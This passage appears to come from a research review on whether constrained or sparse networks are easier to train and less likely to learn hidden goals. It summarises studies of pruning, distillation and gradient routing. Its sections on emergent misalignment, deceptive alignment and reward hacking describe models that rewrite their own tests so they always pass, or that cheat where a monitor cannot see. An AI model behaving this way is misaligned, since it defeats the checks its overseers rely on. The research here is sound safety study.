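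Other evidence on insecure code is inconsistent. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding that, in the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, training on insecure code misaligns only the versions specialised in programming. Drake and Eberstadt found the effect in a general-purpose version with low-rank adapters, in several training runs. But their results come from one family of models, and they didn't repeat every experiment.

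### Why the broad solution may be easier to learn

A model that gives bad medical advice but otherwise behaves well has to recognise medical questions and respond to them differently. A model that gives bad advice about everything doesn't need to make this distinction, and training only on medical examples puts little pressure on it to learn it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues found the general solution more efficient and more stable than the narrow one, and therefore much easier to reach.

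Zhang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and varied how the learning rate rose and fell during training, hoping to find a run that learned the advice just as well but behaved better elsewhere. None of the runs was meaningfully better. In most of their experiments with different models and data, lower training loss went with more misalignment on other questions. These runs all used adapters and the same kind of training, so other methods might still reach the narrow solution.

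Some of the misalignment may come from narrow training in general. Zhang and colleagues trained models on human-written answers to chemistry questions from an internet forum. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and so did the most upvoted ones, though to a lesser extent. Without a control trained on harmless data, researchers comparing model sizes could therefore mistake a general weakness to narrow training for an effect of the bad data.

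Changing the data had a larger effect than changing the learning rate. The models in *Activation Oracles* (2025) were trained on an equal mix of harmful examples and ordinary conversations. Of six models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, only one became significantly misaligned, with 18% bad answers. The conversations may have worked like the blue doors, because "give bad advice about everything" no longer fitted the data, which made the narrow rule the better one without any change in model size.

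The timing fits less well with the idea that the broad solution is easy. Schreiber and Goldstein tested their models repeatedly during training on insecure code. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, before its answers to unrelated questions became significantly worse. If the broad solution were easier in every sense, it should have appeared at least as early as the narrow one. But a solution can be easy to maintain and still slow to learn, as the general method was in the grokking experiments. Betley and colleagues had already suggested a connection with grokking. With the medical data, the broad misbehaviour appeared much earlier, so the order isn't fixed.

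In either case, the broad behaviour doesn't depend on spare capacity, because the same parameters produce both bad advice in general and the bad advice the model is trained to give.

### What a bad answer says about a goal

A model that writes that humanity should be eradicated may have no internal variable that represents this outcome and no tendency to act to bring it about. The persona direction is better evidence than such a statement, because researchers can find it in the activations and use it to change the model's answers. When Drake and Eberstadt added the direction to another model that had shared only the first stage of training, 2.8% of that model's answers became misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction. Removing the persona direction from a model trained on harmful advice cut the rate of misaligned answers from 21% to 10%.

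This resembles the decoding and alteration tests that the planning networks passed. But the direction seems to represent a way of answering rather than an outcome, so researchers can't use it for a retargeting test. The direction also isn't the only source of the behaviour. When Drake and Eberstadt pushed a model away from the direction during training on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%.

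How consistent the bad answers are also matters. A model that gives bad answers 10% of the time on a 100-question test might have a 10% chance of failing on each question (random error), or it might always fail on the same ten (systematic error). The average is the same in both cases. A stable goal should produce errors that repeatedly lean in one direction, but a stable misunderstanding could do so too.

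The errors in emergent misalignment are partly systematic. After training on wrong career advice, the OLMo model in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* failed more often on questions about safety and harm than on most others. Zhang and colleagues used the activations each question produced before the harmful training to predict 20% to 50% of the variation in scores between questions. A question's subject therefore considerably affects whether the model misbehaves. This fits a model that learned a habit and applies it to questions similar enough to its training examples better than it fits a model that pursues a single goal everywhere.

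Models also differ in how they misbehave. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of trained models with exactly the same rate of bad answers on Betley and colleagues' eight questions. In 68% of these pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 in at least one of eight kinds of misbehaviour. Insecure code produced an average score of zero on the eight questions across their models, but a shift of 0.18 towards discrimination. Two models with the same score may therefore have learned different things, so a graph of that score against size can't show how any one goal changes with size.

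A more demanding test would ask for preferences between many outcomes and check whether they fit together. If a model prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C. With three outcomes this is a weak test, since six of the eight possible sets of answers pass it and a model that answered at random would pass 75% of the time. With ten outcomes there are 45 pairs and

10! / 2⁴⁵ ≈ 1 / 10,000,000

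of the possible sets of answers are consistent, so a model would almost never pass by luck. It could still pass without having a goal. A larger model might be more consistent only because it understands the questions better or because its training text was more consistent. A researcher would then have to find the variable behind the answers and check that changing it changed what the model did, as well as what it said it preferred.

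The same caution applies to deception, which increased more than any other misbehaviour in nine of Domingues and colleagues' 13 datasets. They measured deception by comparing answers with a reference answer or a known fact, and the models already had high rates of it before the harmful training. A higher score means a model gives more answers that the judges count as deceptive, not that it is deceptively aligned. To look for deceptive alignment, researchers would have to vary whether the model believed it was in training and check whether its behaviour changed.

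## Whether constrained networks are easier to train

People who favour small or constrained networks sometimes expect them to be easier to train as well as safer. "Easier" can mean that gradient descent reaches a low loss more reliably, that the network needs fewer training examples to do well on new ones, or that training takes less computation. A constraint can help in one of these ways and hurt in another.

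Small networks seem to have a clear advantage in computation. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, use the standard estimate that training a transformer takes about

6 × N × D

operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Halving the size therefore halves the cost of each token. But the total also depends on how many tokens the network needs. *Train Large, Then Compress* (2020) reports that larger transformers learn in fewer steps and also in less time. Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters needs 20 billion tokens to reach a certain loss, and one with 2 billion parameters needs 8 billion. The larger model then costs 20% less to train to that loss, though it costs more to run afterwards.

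### Getting stuck at the smallest size

A network can be large enough to represent a solution and still fail to learn it. The standard small example is XOR, the problem of telling whether two inputs are the same or different. Brutzkus and Globerson (2018), in *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?*, analyse a version in which each input is 1 or −1, and the output should be positive if the inputs match and negative if they differ. The smallest network that can solve this problem has two neurons that add to the output and two that subtract from it.

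An adding neuron has no bias, so its totals for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are opposites. ReLU turns the negative one into zero, so the neuron responds to only one of the two inputs. The network needs an adding neuron for each, but with random starting weights there is a 50% chance that both respond to the same one. Suppose both respond to (1, 1). Neither is active for (−1, −1), so training on that input doesn't change their weights. Training on (1, 1) pushes the weights further from (−1, −1), and the other two inputs don't move them towards it or away from it, so the network will never get (−1, −1) right.

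The subtracting neurons have the same problem, so the smallest network succeeds at most a quarter of the time. With k neurons of each kind, the chance that the starting weights cover all four inputs is

(1 − 2^(1−k))²

which is 25% for k = 2, 88% for k = 5 and 99.6% for k = 10. Brutzkus and Globerson prove that gradient descent finds a solution more than 99% of the time if k is above 16.

*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) trained a more ordinary network on XOR, 1,000 times at each size. Two hidden neurons are enough to represent the solution.

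| Hidden neurons | Runs that learned the right answers | Runs that reached zero loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.1% | 17.6% |
| 4 | 78.3% | 55.3% |
| 6 | 92.5% | 76.8% |
| 10 | 98.5% | 92.9% |

An engineer could rerun the smallest network until it reached zero loss, which would take 5.7 attempts on average. That network has 9 parameters, and the one with ten hidden neurons has 41. If we measure compute as parameters times attempts, the small network uses about 51 units and the large one about 44, so the smallest network saves no compute even when it can be rerun.

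The problem can get worse as the task grows. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) trained networks to reproduce the outputs of a target network of the same form. They counted how often training ended in a spurious local minimum, a point where every small change would raise the loss even though a lower loss is possible.

| Neurons in the target | Stuck with the same number | Stuck with one extra | Stuck with two extra |
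|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | None |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | None |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | None |

An 18-neuron network would need about ten attempts to match an 18-neuron target. A 20-neuron network matched it in all 1,000 runs, with only about 11% more computation per step.

### Why extra neurons help

Each extra neuron adds directions in which gradient descent can move. A point that is a minimum in the small network may then become a saddle point, from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, prove that this happens to certain symmetric minima in networks like Safran and Shamir's. Less symmetric minima need more extra neurons to become saddle points.

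A larger network is also likely to have a solution closer to its starting point. Suppose the output is the sum of n weights and has to rise by 1. If each weight rises by 1/n, the distance between the old and new settings is

√(n × 1/n²) = 1/√n

This is 0.5 for four weights and 0.01 for 10,000. The weights of a real network interact in more complicated ways, but a wide network can likewise spread a correction over many weights, so that none has to move far.

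The same extra directions can lead gradient descent away from the most compact solution. *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks* (2018) found that the two-neuron solution to XOR is a saddle point in a larger network. The smallest solution the larger networks reached in these experiments used three neurons.

Extra neurons don't always remove obstacles to training. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) constructs, for a restricted type of network, a spurious minimum that remains however wide the network becomes. The training method also matters. *Local minima in training of neural networks* (2016) reports that gradient descent could solve XOR with two hidden neurons when it estimated the gradient from a few examples at a time, but sometimes failed when it used all the examples at once. Adam, a more aggressive optimizer, tended to get stuck more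 often.

### Beyond the size that just fits the data

As models grow, their test error often rises to a peak around the size at which they can just fit their training data, then falls again. This pattern is called model-wise double descent. Statisticians traditionally expected models with too many parameters to do badly on new data, because such models can fit noise in their training data.

A model with at most two weights can show why. It estimates a quantity from imperfect measurements by multiplying each measurement by a weight and adding the results. It has one training example, in which the quantity is 1, the first measurement is 0.2 and the second is 1.1. In the test case, the quantity and both measurements are 1.

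| Weights | Training error | Estimate in the test case | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One (first measurement only) | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Two | 0 | 1.04 | 0.04 |

With one weight, only a weight of 5 fits the example, because 5 × 0.2 = 1, and a weight that large greatly magnifies the error in the first measurement. With two weights, infinitely many pairs fit. Gradient descent from zero changes each weight in proportion to its measurement and arrives at 0.16 and 0.88, the smallest pair that fits, which relies mostly on the better measurement. There would have been no peak if the first measurement had happened to be accurate, but a model that can only just fit its data cannot avoid extreme weights when the errors are unfavourable. Weight decay can reduce the peak by penalising such weights.

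Brutzkus and Globerson give a different reason why a larger network may generalise better. They extended XOR to long inputs of many pairs. The correct answer is positive if at least one pair matches, as either (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Most positive training examples contain both kinds of matching pair, so a small network can fit the training data by detecting only one kind, and then fail on inputs that contain only the other. A wide network starts with neurons pointing in more directions and usually finds both. Its surplus neurons cluster around a few directions during training, so in this small example the spare capacity mostly holds copies of useful neurons and does not add complicated new rules.

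Double descent makes the definition of "adequate" important for the sparseness proposal. The smallest network that fits its training data perfectly may be one of the worst sizes for new data. Developers can avoid choosing it by judging adequacy on a separate test dataset. This is less of a concern for large language models, which are already far past the peak that Morris and colleagues observed.

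### Lottery tickets

Engineers can often remove most of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy, a procedure called pruning. A much smaller network can therefore do the same job, but training one from scratch often gives worse results. One proposed explanation is Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis, that a large network trains well because it contains a "winning ticket", a small subnetwork whose random starting weights happen to suit the task.

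To find a small network that trains well, the researchers trained a larger one, removed its least important neurons or weights, reset the rest to their original starting values, and trained what remained. In the XOR experiment, they cut networks from ten hidden neurons to two. About 80% of the attempts produced a network that reached zero loss, compared with 17.6% for networks with two hidden neurons and new random weights.

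Ten neurons contain 45 different pairs. If each pair had an independent 17.6% chance of winning the lottery, at least one would win 99.98% of the time. But the pairs overlap, so their chances aren't independent. Five pairs with no neuron in common would produce at least one winner only 62% of the time. The ten-neuron network's actual success rate, 92.9%, lies between these rough estimates, as one would expect if overlapping pairs give it more than five chances but fewer than 45.

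Frankle and Carbin found the same pattern in networks that recognise handwritten digits. With 91% of the weights removed, winning tickets learned 39% faster on average than the full network. Tickets given new random weights learned more slowly and were less accurate. A small network can therefore be easier to train in every sense, but only with the right connections and starting weights. Frankle and Carbin had to train the large network to find these.

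Later work has not removed this requirement. In *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) explain that a ticket's pattern of connections normally works only with its original starting weights, which they attribute to the order of the neurons. Two networks may learn much the same features but in different neurons, so a pattern from one cuts the wrong connections in the other. Rearranging the pattern to match the second network improved accuracy, but they had to train both full networks to find the arrangement. Even then, the sparse network did not train well from its initial random weights and needed weights from slightly later in training.

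An engineer who wants to train the smallest adequate network from scratch would therefore have to guess its size, its connections and suitable starting weights. The hypothesis doesn't rule out a way to guess these with little computation, and Frankle and Carbin hoped that studying winning tickets would lead to one.

### Training a large model and cutting it down

*Train Large, Then Compress* concludes that developers with limited resources should train a large model and then compress it heavily. In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is better than training the small model directly. They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, removed about half of its parameters and trained the rest on another 50 billion tokens. For comparison, they trained models of the reduced size from scratch, on either 50 billion or all 250 billion tokens.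 The table gives average accuracy on eight tests for four of the pruning methods.

| What the method removes | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | Pruned from the large model | From scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers (Minitron-depth) | 60.7% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Width (Minitron-width) | 59.9% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| Layers and width (Sheared LLaMA) | 58.4% | 65.9% | 65.3% |
| Individual weights (Wanda) | 61.6% | 68.1% | 67.2% |

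The pruned models started out clearly ahead, but the models trained from scratch on all the data did about as well, and sometimes better, with less computation. For a reduced model with 4.5 billion parameters, parameters times tokens is 1,125 billion billion for training from scratch. Training the large model and then retraining the pruned one takes 1,825 billion billion, about 60% more. If someone else has already trained the large model, only the retraining remains, and pruning takes much less computation than training from scratch. Pruning's advantage shrank as Xu and colleagues removed more of the model, and nearly vanished when they removed 81% of it.

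This is more encouraging for small networks than the XOR experiments were. A language model with 4.5 billion parameters learns reliably, though less well than a larger model could. Unlike the language model, the two-neuron network is the smallest that can represent an exact solution to its task, and it fails in most runs.

The sparseness proposal was for developers to shrink a network during training, which is closer to pruning than to starting small. But the network would still be large while it learned most of what it knows, so a goal that needed spare capacity to form would have it. Pruning might not remove that goal if it shared weights with something useful.

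### Structure that saves data

Some constraints reduce the number of examples a network needs. The best-known is convolution, in which a network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. A layer that turns a 28-by-28-pixel image into a grid of the same size needs 784 × 784 = 614,656 weights if every output can depend on every pixel. A convolution over three-by-three patches needs nine. It also doesn't have to learn to detect edges separately in each part of the image.

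More data can make up for a lack of such structure. Vision transformers, which researchers at Google introduced in 2020, had much less built-in structure specific to images than convolutional networks. They did worse when trained on moderately large collections of images, but matched or surpassed the best convolutional networks when trained on very large ones.

Brehmer and colleagues tested how long such an advantage lasts in a problem with exact symmetries. Their networks had to predict how solid objects would move and collide. If someone rotates the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, the correct prediction rotates with it. A network is equivariant if its structure guarantees this:

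f(g · x) = g · f(x)

Here x is the scene, f is the network and g is a rotation, reflection or shift. The researchers compared a transformer that had this property with a standard one.

With little data, the equivariant transformer did much better. The standard transformer could learn the symmetry and close the gap through data augmentation, by training on randomly rotated, reflected and shifted copies of the scenes, but it had to go through the data thousands of times.

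With practically unlimited data, the equivariant transformer still had about half the loss of the standard one for the same amount of computation. By the researchers' fitted formula, the standard transformer would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its loss. The standard transformer's loss was 2.3 times the equivariant one's at the smallest amount of computation tested and 1.8 times at the largest, but the formulas are too uncertain to show whether the ratio would keep falling. The largest amount tested was also about a millionth of that used for the largest language models at the time.

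The equivariant network used fewer parameters but did about ten times as much computation per parameter, so a constraint on parameters need not limit computation. The comparison counts theoretical operations, and training times can differ by a factor of ten for the same count. Brehmer and colleagues studied only one task. They mention that the developers of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, found no benefit in equivariance and used data augmentation instead.

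### Sparse networks in reinforcement learning

The strongest evidence that a constraint can help gradient descent itself comes from deep reinforcement learning, where making a network larger often makes it worse. In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Ma, Li and colleagues trained simulated dogs and humanoids to walk and run. Controlling the dog means choosing 38 numbers at every step. Each agent had one network that chose actions and a larger one, the critic, that estimated future reward.

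Before training, the researchers permanently removed between 10% and 90% of the connections, chosen at random, from a standard agent with about 4.5 million parameters and a large one with about 109 million. With all connections in place, performance fell as agents grew beyond about 17 million parameters. Large agents improved as the researchers removed more connections, and earned up to 40% more reward than large agents that kept them all. The standard agent improved a little with light pruning but got much worse when it lost most of its connections.

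Removing 90% of the large agent's connections still leaves about 11 million, more than the standard agent started with. In a separate comparison, Ma and colleagues held the number of remaining parameters constant and increased the number of neurons. The larger, sparser networks did better than smaller, fully connected ones. The best design was therefore a large network with few connections per neuron, rather than the smallest network that can do the task.

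Ma and colleagues explain the benefit by pointing out that the training data in reinforcement learning change as the agent improves, because it encounters new situations and the critic's targets shift. In the large critics with all their connections, many neurons became nearly inactive and the gradients shrank, so the critics gradually lost their ability to learn. Large sparse critics mostly avoided this, and updating them for one situation interfered less with what they had learned about others.

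Most of these measurements show only that the problems occurred together with poor performance. A more direct test restarted parts of training with fresh weights. This greatly helped the large agents with all their connections, but not the large sparse ones, which suggests that the sparse agents had kept their ability to learn. Losing that ability is less of a problem in supervised training, where the data stay fixed, so the result may not carry over to ordinary language-model training. Sparsity also need not reduce the computation that training requires. Ma and colleagues removed weights by multiplying them by zero, and ordinary hardware would usually still carry out those multiplications.

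### Constraints that match the task

Convolution and equivariance help because they rule out wrong solutions, though the same constraint can be harmful in another task. A network that treats all rotations of an image alike needs fewer examples to recognise a coin, but it can't distinguish a 6 from a 9. Ma and colleagues' sparsity suits the agent's learning process more than its task, and it helps only if enough connections remain. A limit on size alone isn't matched to the task, so it removes good solutions along with bad ones and can make the remaining good ones harder to reach.

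A constraint that makes a task easier to learn can also make planning easier to learn. The Sokoban agent's grid-shaped memory, for example, probably helped such a small network learn to plan.

Matching constraints could also affect which goal a network learns. In the mazes with red doors, for example, a network that received only black-and-white images couldn't learn to seek red things, however large it was. But the designer would have to know in advance that colour was the misleading feature, and the network might still learn some other proxy, such as heading for anything with a handle.

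## Ways to constrain a network and what they cost

Unlike a limit on size, some constraints give an engineer some choice over what the network loses. A limit on serial depth, discussed above, mainly restricts long hidden reasoning. Others limit which connections the network has, what data it learns from, which parameters an example can change, or what people ask the system to do. Researchers have tested several of these methods, but they nearly always measured abilities or behaviour, not goals.

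### Networks with most weights at zero

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) limits the number of connections in a network. The researchers trained transformers to predict Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights in each grid of weights and set the rest to zero. They allowed all the weights at first and gradually lowered the number, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero. A neuron in such a network has few connections, which makes training less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

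The aim was to make the networks easier to understand. To measure this, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which a network had to choose between two ways of continuing a program. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it with every other part of the network frozen at its average activation. At the same overall loss, the circuits in a sparse network were about a sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary, "dense" network. Disabling only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, so the network did depend on it.

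One task was to close text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens in a transformer, then copies the second neuron's value to the position where the closing mark belongs.

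Understanding a circuit can also help researchers predict its mistakes. In another task, the network had to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list was nested inside another. Its circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the network correctly closes the list with two brackets. Among 40 tokens, they give an average of only 0.05, so the network should wrongly use one. Gao and colleagues confirmed that their network made this mistake on long lists, and found that dense networks of similar ability did too.

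When the total number of weights stayed the same, setting more of them to zero shrank the circuits but made the networks worse at predicting code. A wider network with the same number of nonzero weights had smaller circuits and predicted code better. One reason is that the positions of the nonzero weights also hold information. Recording those positions takes about 4.7 bits per nonzero weight if one weight in 10 is nonzero, and about 11.4 bits if one in 1,000 is. The best way to get an understandable network was therefore to make it large and set most of its weights to zero, which is not what the sparseness proposal recommends.

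The main drawback of sparse networks is the computation they need, which Gao and colleagues estimate at 100 to 1,000 times that of dense networks of the same ability, both in training and in use. As in Ma and colleagues' experiments, the zeros save ordinary chips little work, because these chips multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Gao and colleagues think that sparse networks will probably never match the most capable models. They also had difficulty keeping circuits understandable in networks with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on interpreting networks, still lists both problems.

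Even in a sparse network, most of the important nonzero weights remain hard to explain individually. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports an automated method that found explanations for up to 20–30% of the nonzero weights with a large effect on the loss, compared with 0–3% in dense networks.

None of the 20 tasks involved an outcome that the network could bring about, so they don't test whether sparsity affects goals. Gao and colleagues suggest that researchers could train a sparse network to mirror a dense one on a narrow subject such as deception or goal-seeking. They tried this on simpler behaviours. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse network and carried the change over to the dense one, the dense network became more likely to choose the other mark. The same method might help researchers find a goal-like internal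 state, but sparsity wouldn't necessarily stop one from forming. Hubinger and colleagues even expected sparse connections to favour compact solutions such as search.

### Cutting a general model down to one skill

A narrow network has only the abilities its users need. A coding assistant that knew nothing about people or its own training would lack much of what it needs to deceive anyone. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) studies two ways to make such a network: training it only on narrow data, and removing parts of a general network.

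Training a network only on data for one narrow skill can make that skill much harder to learn. The researchers gave networks strings of 64 ones and zeros, plus a signal for which task to do. In each of four easy tasks, the network had to determine whether the number of ones among four particular digits was odd or even. In a hard task, it had to do the same for all 16 of those digits together. Of 40 networks trained on the hard task alone, none learned it within 2 billion examples. When the training data also included the easy tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard one, usually within 200 million examples.

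One reason for the difference is that there are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 digits out of 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. A network that can already answer the four easy questions only has to combine the answers. Michaud and colleagues admit that the task is contrived, and note that self-driving cars work without learning from a broad collection of text. Still, if real skills build on one another in this way, a developer may have to train a general network first and narrow it afterwards.

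Narrowing is difficult because different skills often share neurons. In networks that had learned two separate families of these tasks, the researchers removed the neurons that mattered least for one family, then briefly retrained the rest. Even after they removed as many neurons as they could without permanently losing ability on the first family, the networks could often recover some ability on the second. How much they could recover depended strongly on the random starting weights.

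A penalty on whole neurons worked better. Michaud and colleagues trained the networks further on the family they wanted to keep, and added this term to the loss:

λ × Σ over neurons √(sum of the neuron's squared weights)

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary weight decay pushes less on smaller weights, whereas this penalty pushes a neuron's weights towards zero with the same total force however small they are. Neurons that the wanted tasks don't need therefore shrink until an engineer can remove them. After this training, the networks could no longer recover the unwanted skills, however many or few neurons the researchers removed.

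The results for a real language model are less complete. The researchers cut down Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, and retrained it on Python code. The smaller model reached a given loss on Python with much less data than a new network of the same size. But after some retraining, removing parts at random worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least relevant to Python, so the model apparently had no separate set of Python neurons. The researchers didn't test what else the smaller models could still do, so the experiment shows how to keep one skill using less data but not whether the model loses its other skills. They did not look for goals in any of these networks.

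### Training a new network on the old one's outputs

Pruning keeps some of the original weights, and unwanted machinery may survive in them. Distillation avoids this by training a new "student" network only on the outputs of a "teacher". In Michaud and colleagues' experiments, however, distillation needed more data than pruning to reach the same loss on Python code, even with a teacher of 8 billion parameters.

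*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) claims that distillation makes the removal of an ability harder to reverse. Developers can suppress an ability in a trained network with a method called unlearning, but the ability often returns after a little further training, which suggests that much of it was still there. The researchers suppressed an ability in one network, the teacher, and then trained a second network, the student, to copy it from random starting weights. One set of experiments used models trained on Korean and English, and another used models trained on arithmetic and English. The researchers compared the results with those of a model that had never seen the unwanted data.

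Training the student to copy the teacher took as many steps as training the teacher had, so the method takes a lot of compute for a large model. A smaller student would need less compute per step, but it might copy the wanted abilities less well.

Distillation might remove a hidden goal for the same reason. If the goal never affects the teacher's outputs on the data used for distillation, the student has nothing to learn it from. But a goal that affects even some of these outputs could pass to the student, and the student could also develop a wrong goal of its own while learning to behave like the teacher. Results on languages and arithmetic can't show whether distillation removes hidden goals. Researchers would need to train a student only on the moves of a teacher with a known goal, such as the Sokoban agent, and check whether the student had the same internal plan.

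### Confining knowledge to parts that developers can remove

Gradient routing makes an unwanted ability easier to remove by controlling where the network learns it. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) set aside part of a network for that ability. Training examples with the unwanted content mainly change that part, because the researchers block or weaken the gradients elsewhere. After training, they delete it. The network therefore keeps the same total capacity during training, with some of it reserved for what the developer plans to remove.

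In its simplest form, the update for a weight outside the removable part is

new w = w − η × m × (∂L/∂w)

where m is 0 for examples labelled as unwanted and 1 for all others.

Developers can leave the unwanted examples they label out of training, but they always miss some, and routing can limit what the network learns from those. Suppose a network's output for an unwanted example is r + f, where r is a weight in the main part and f a weight in the removable part. Both start at 0, and the correct output is 1. Training on labelled examples changes only f, raising it to 0.9. The error on an unlabelled example is then only 0.1, so the gradient for r is a tenth of what it would have been at the start. The main part learns little because the removable part already produces most of the correct output. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption.

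The researchers tested routing on children's stories, treating any story that mentioned trees, forests or woodland as unwanted. When they labelled only some of these stories, routing reduced the network's ability to predict unwanted stories more than leaving out the labelled ones did. It also made the network worse at predicting other stories, and this effect grew as they routed more data. In a model with 700 million parameters, they routed 20 words and word parts related to virology. Deleting the removable part at first harmed the model's predictions of ordinary text even more than its predictions of virology text. A short period of retraining repaired most of the damage on ordinary text, but virology text remained harder to predict even after retraining on two examples of it.

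Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reduced this damage in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and confined biology to one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. They switched these parts off during training on some non-biology articles, so the rest of the network learned to work without them. The method slowed learning of other subjects by about 5% or 6%, depending on the calculation, compared with normal training.

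They then tried to teach the model biology again. The table shows how much biology text it took to bring each model back to the level of one trained normally.

| How the researchers removed biology | Biology text needed to relearn it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (a method called RMU) | 13 million tokens |
| Leaving out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million tokens |
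| Gradient routing | 92 million tokens |

Routing was about as hard to reverse as never showing the model the articles, and it preserved more of the model's knowledge of medicine and chemistry than the strictest filter did. Some of the slow relearning may be due to the routed model being slightly worse overall. Shilov and colleagues expect that a user could get around the removal by putting the missing information into the prompt.

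In these experiments, removing a language worked better in larger models. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove Spanish. In one case, the largest model was trained on 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, its Spanish was about as good as that of a normal model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. Smaller models retained more Spanish. The larger network separated the two languages better, even though one might have expected it to have more places where Spanish could survive. All the models were tiny, however, and nobody knows whether the trend continues at larger sizes.

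A later method called GRAM trains several removable modules together, so a developer can give different users different combinations of abilities. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) tested it on subjects such as Lisp, a relatively rare programming language. Removing a module gave results close to those of training without the data on that subject. GRAM needed no extra training computation, and the modules added at most 10% to the parameters in use in one part of each layer. With data filtering, the developer would have to train a separate model for every combination.

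### Routing cheating instead of knowledge

Gradient routing can also remove unwanted behaviour such as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way the developer didn't intend. Developers can use a monitor to detect reward hacking and subtract reward, but if the monitor misses some kinds of cheating, the penalty trains the model to use them. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) left the reward unchanged and used the monitor to decide which parameters to update.

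The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 26 from 3, 5 and 7 (3 × 7 + 5). It also had to return the program that tested its answer, and it could cheat by changing that program. The monitor detected when the model replaced the test with one that always passed, but not when it removed the rule that each number may be used only once.

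When the researchers punished detected cheating, the model stopped replacing the test but removed the rule in about 26% of its attempts, so a developer who trusted the monitor would have wrongly concluded that it no longer cheated. For routing, the researchers first gave the model two adapters made of new neurons, and training on detected cheating changed only one of them. Before they deleted that adapter, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards it hardly cheated, and its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When they deleted an adapter after training without routing, the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts.

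Undetected cheating probably didn't develop because the model was already getting its reward from the detected kind. That can't explain the result of a second experiment, in which a 32-billion-parameter model learned from a fixed set of programming examples. Half of the examples contained cheating, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. When they later told the model to cheat on 99 new tasks, it never did, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30% of them. But the researchers trained each model only once, and without the instruction to cheat, the differences between most methods were small.

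Ward and colleagues also report that the model often learned the intended task less well than with an ordinary penalty. They add that it may learn part of a useful skill in the adapter that developers later delete, and that if it cheats in every attempt, it never produces an honest solution to learn from. Their method also trains the model in a second environment with only the adapter it will keep. Without this step, performance on the intended task fell to nearly zero in two of six simpler environments.

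### A removable destination

Gradient routing has come closest to being tested on goals in a small experiment in the 2024 paper. An agent moved around a five-by-five grid with a diamond square and a ghost square, and the researchers wanted it to go to the diamond. They could see which square it had reached in only some episodes, but the agent could tell in advance which squares they were watching.

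With an ordinary reward, the agent lost a point for reaching a watched ghost and gained a point for reaching any other special square, including an unwatched ghost. It learned to avoid watched ghosts and go to nearby unwatched ones. The agent needed no hidden goal to learn this behaviour, which looks like deception, because the reward favoured exactly that.

With routing, the agent had two modules, one for diamonds and one for the other kind of square. When the researchers could see which square the agent had reached, they updated only the module for that kind of square. They then used the diamond module by itself, and the agent went to diamonds even when they couldn't see where it went. With 5% of squares under observation, it did about as well as agents trained by the other methods with six times as much observation.

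Cloud and colleagues therefore removed a tendency to seek one outcome and left the agent able to seek another. We learn more about goals from this than from removing knowledge of biology. But they didn't look for a variable inside each module that represented its destination, or overwrite one to send the agent elsewhere. They also knew both destinations beforehand. Developers can't label examples of a goal they haven't thought of, and a deceptively aligned network would try not to produce any. Absorption could help only if the unknown goal used some of the same parts of the network as behaviour that developers had labelled.

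### Building in the search

A designer can instead give a network an optimizer before training. If this search procedure is good, learning another one would improve performance less, and the designer at least knows where the supplied one is.

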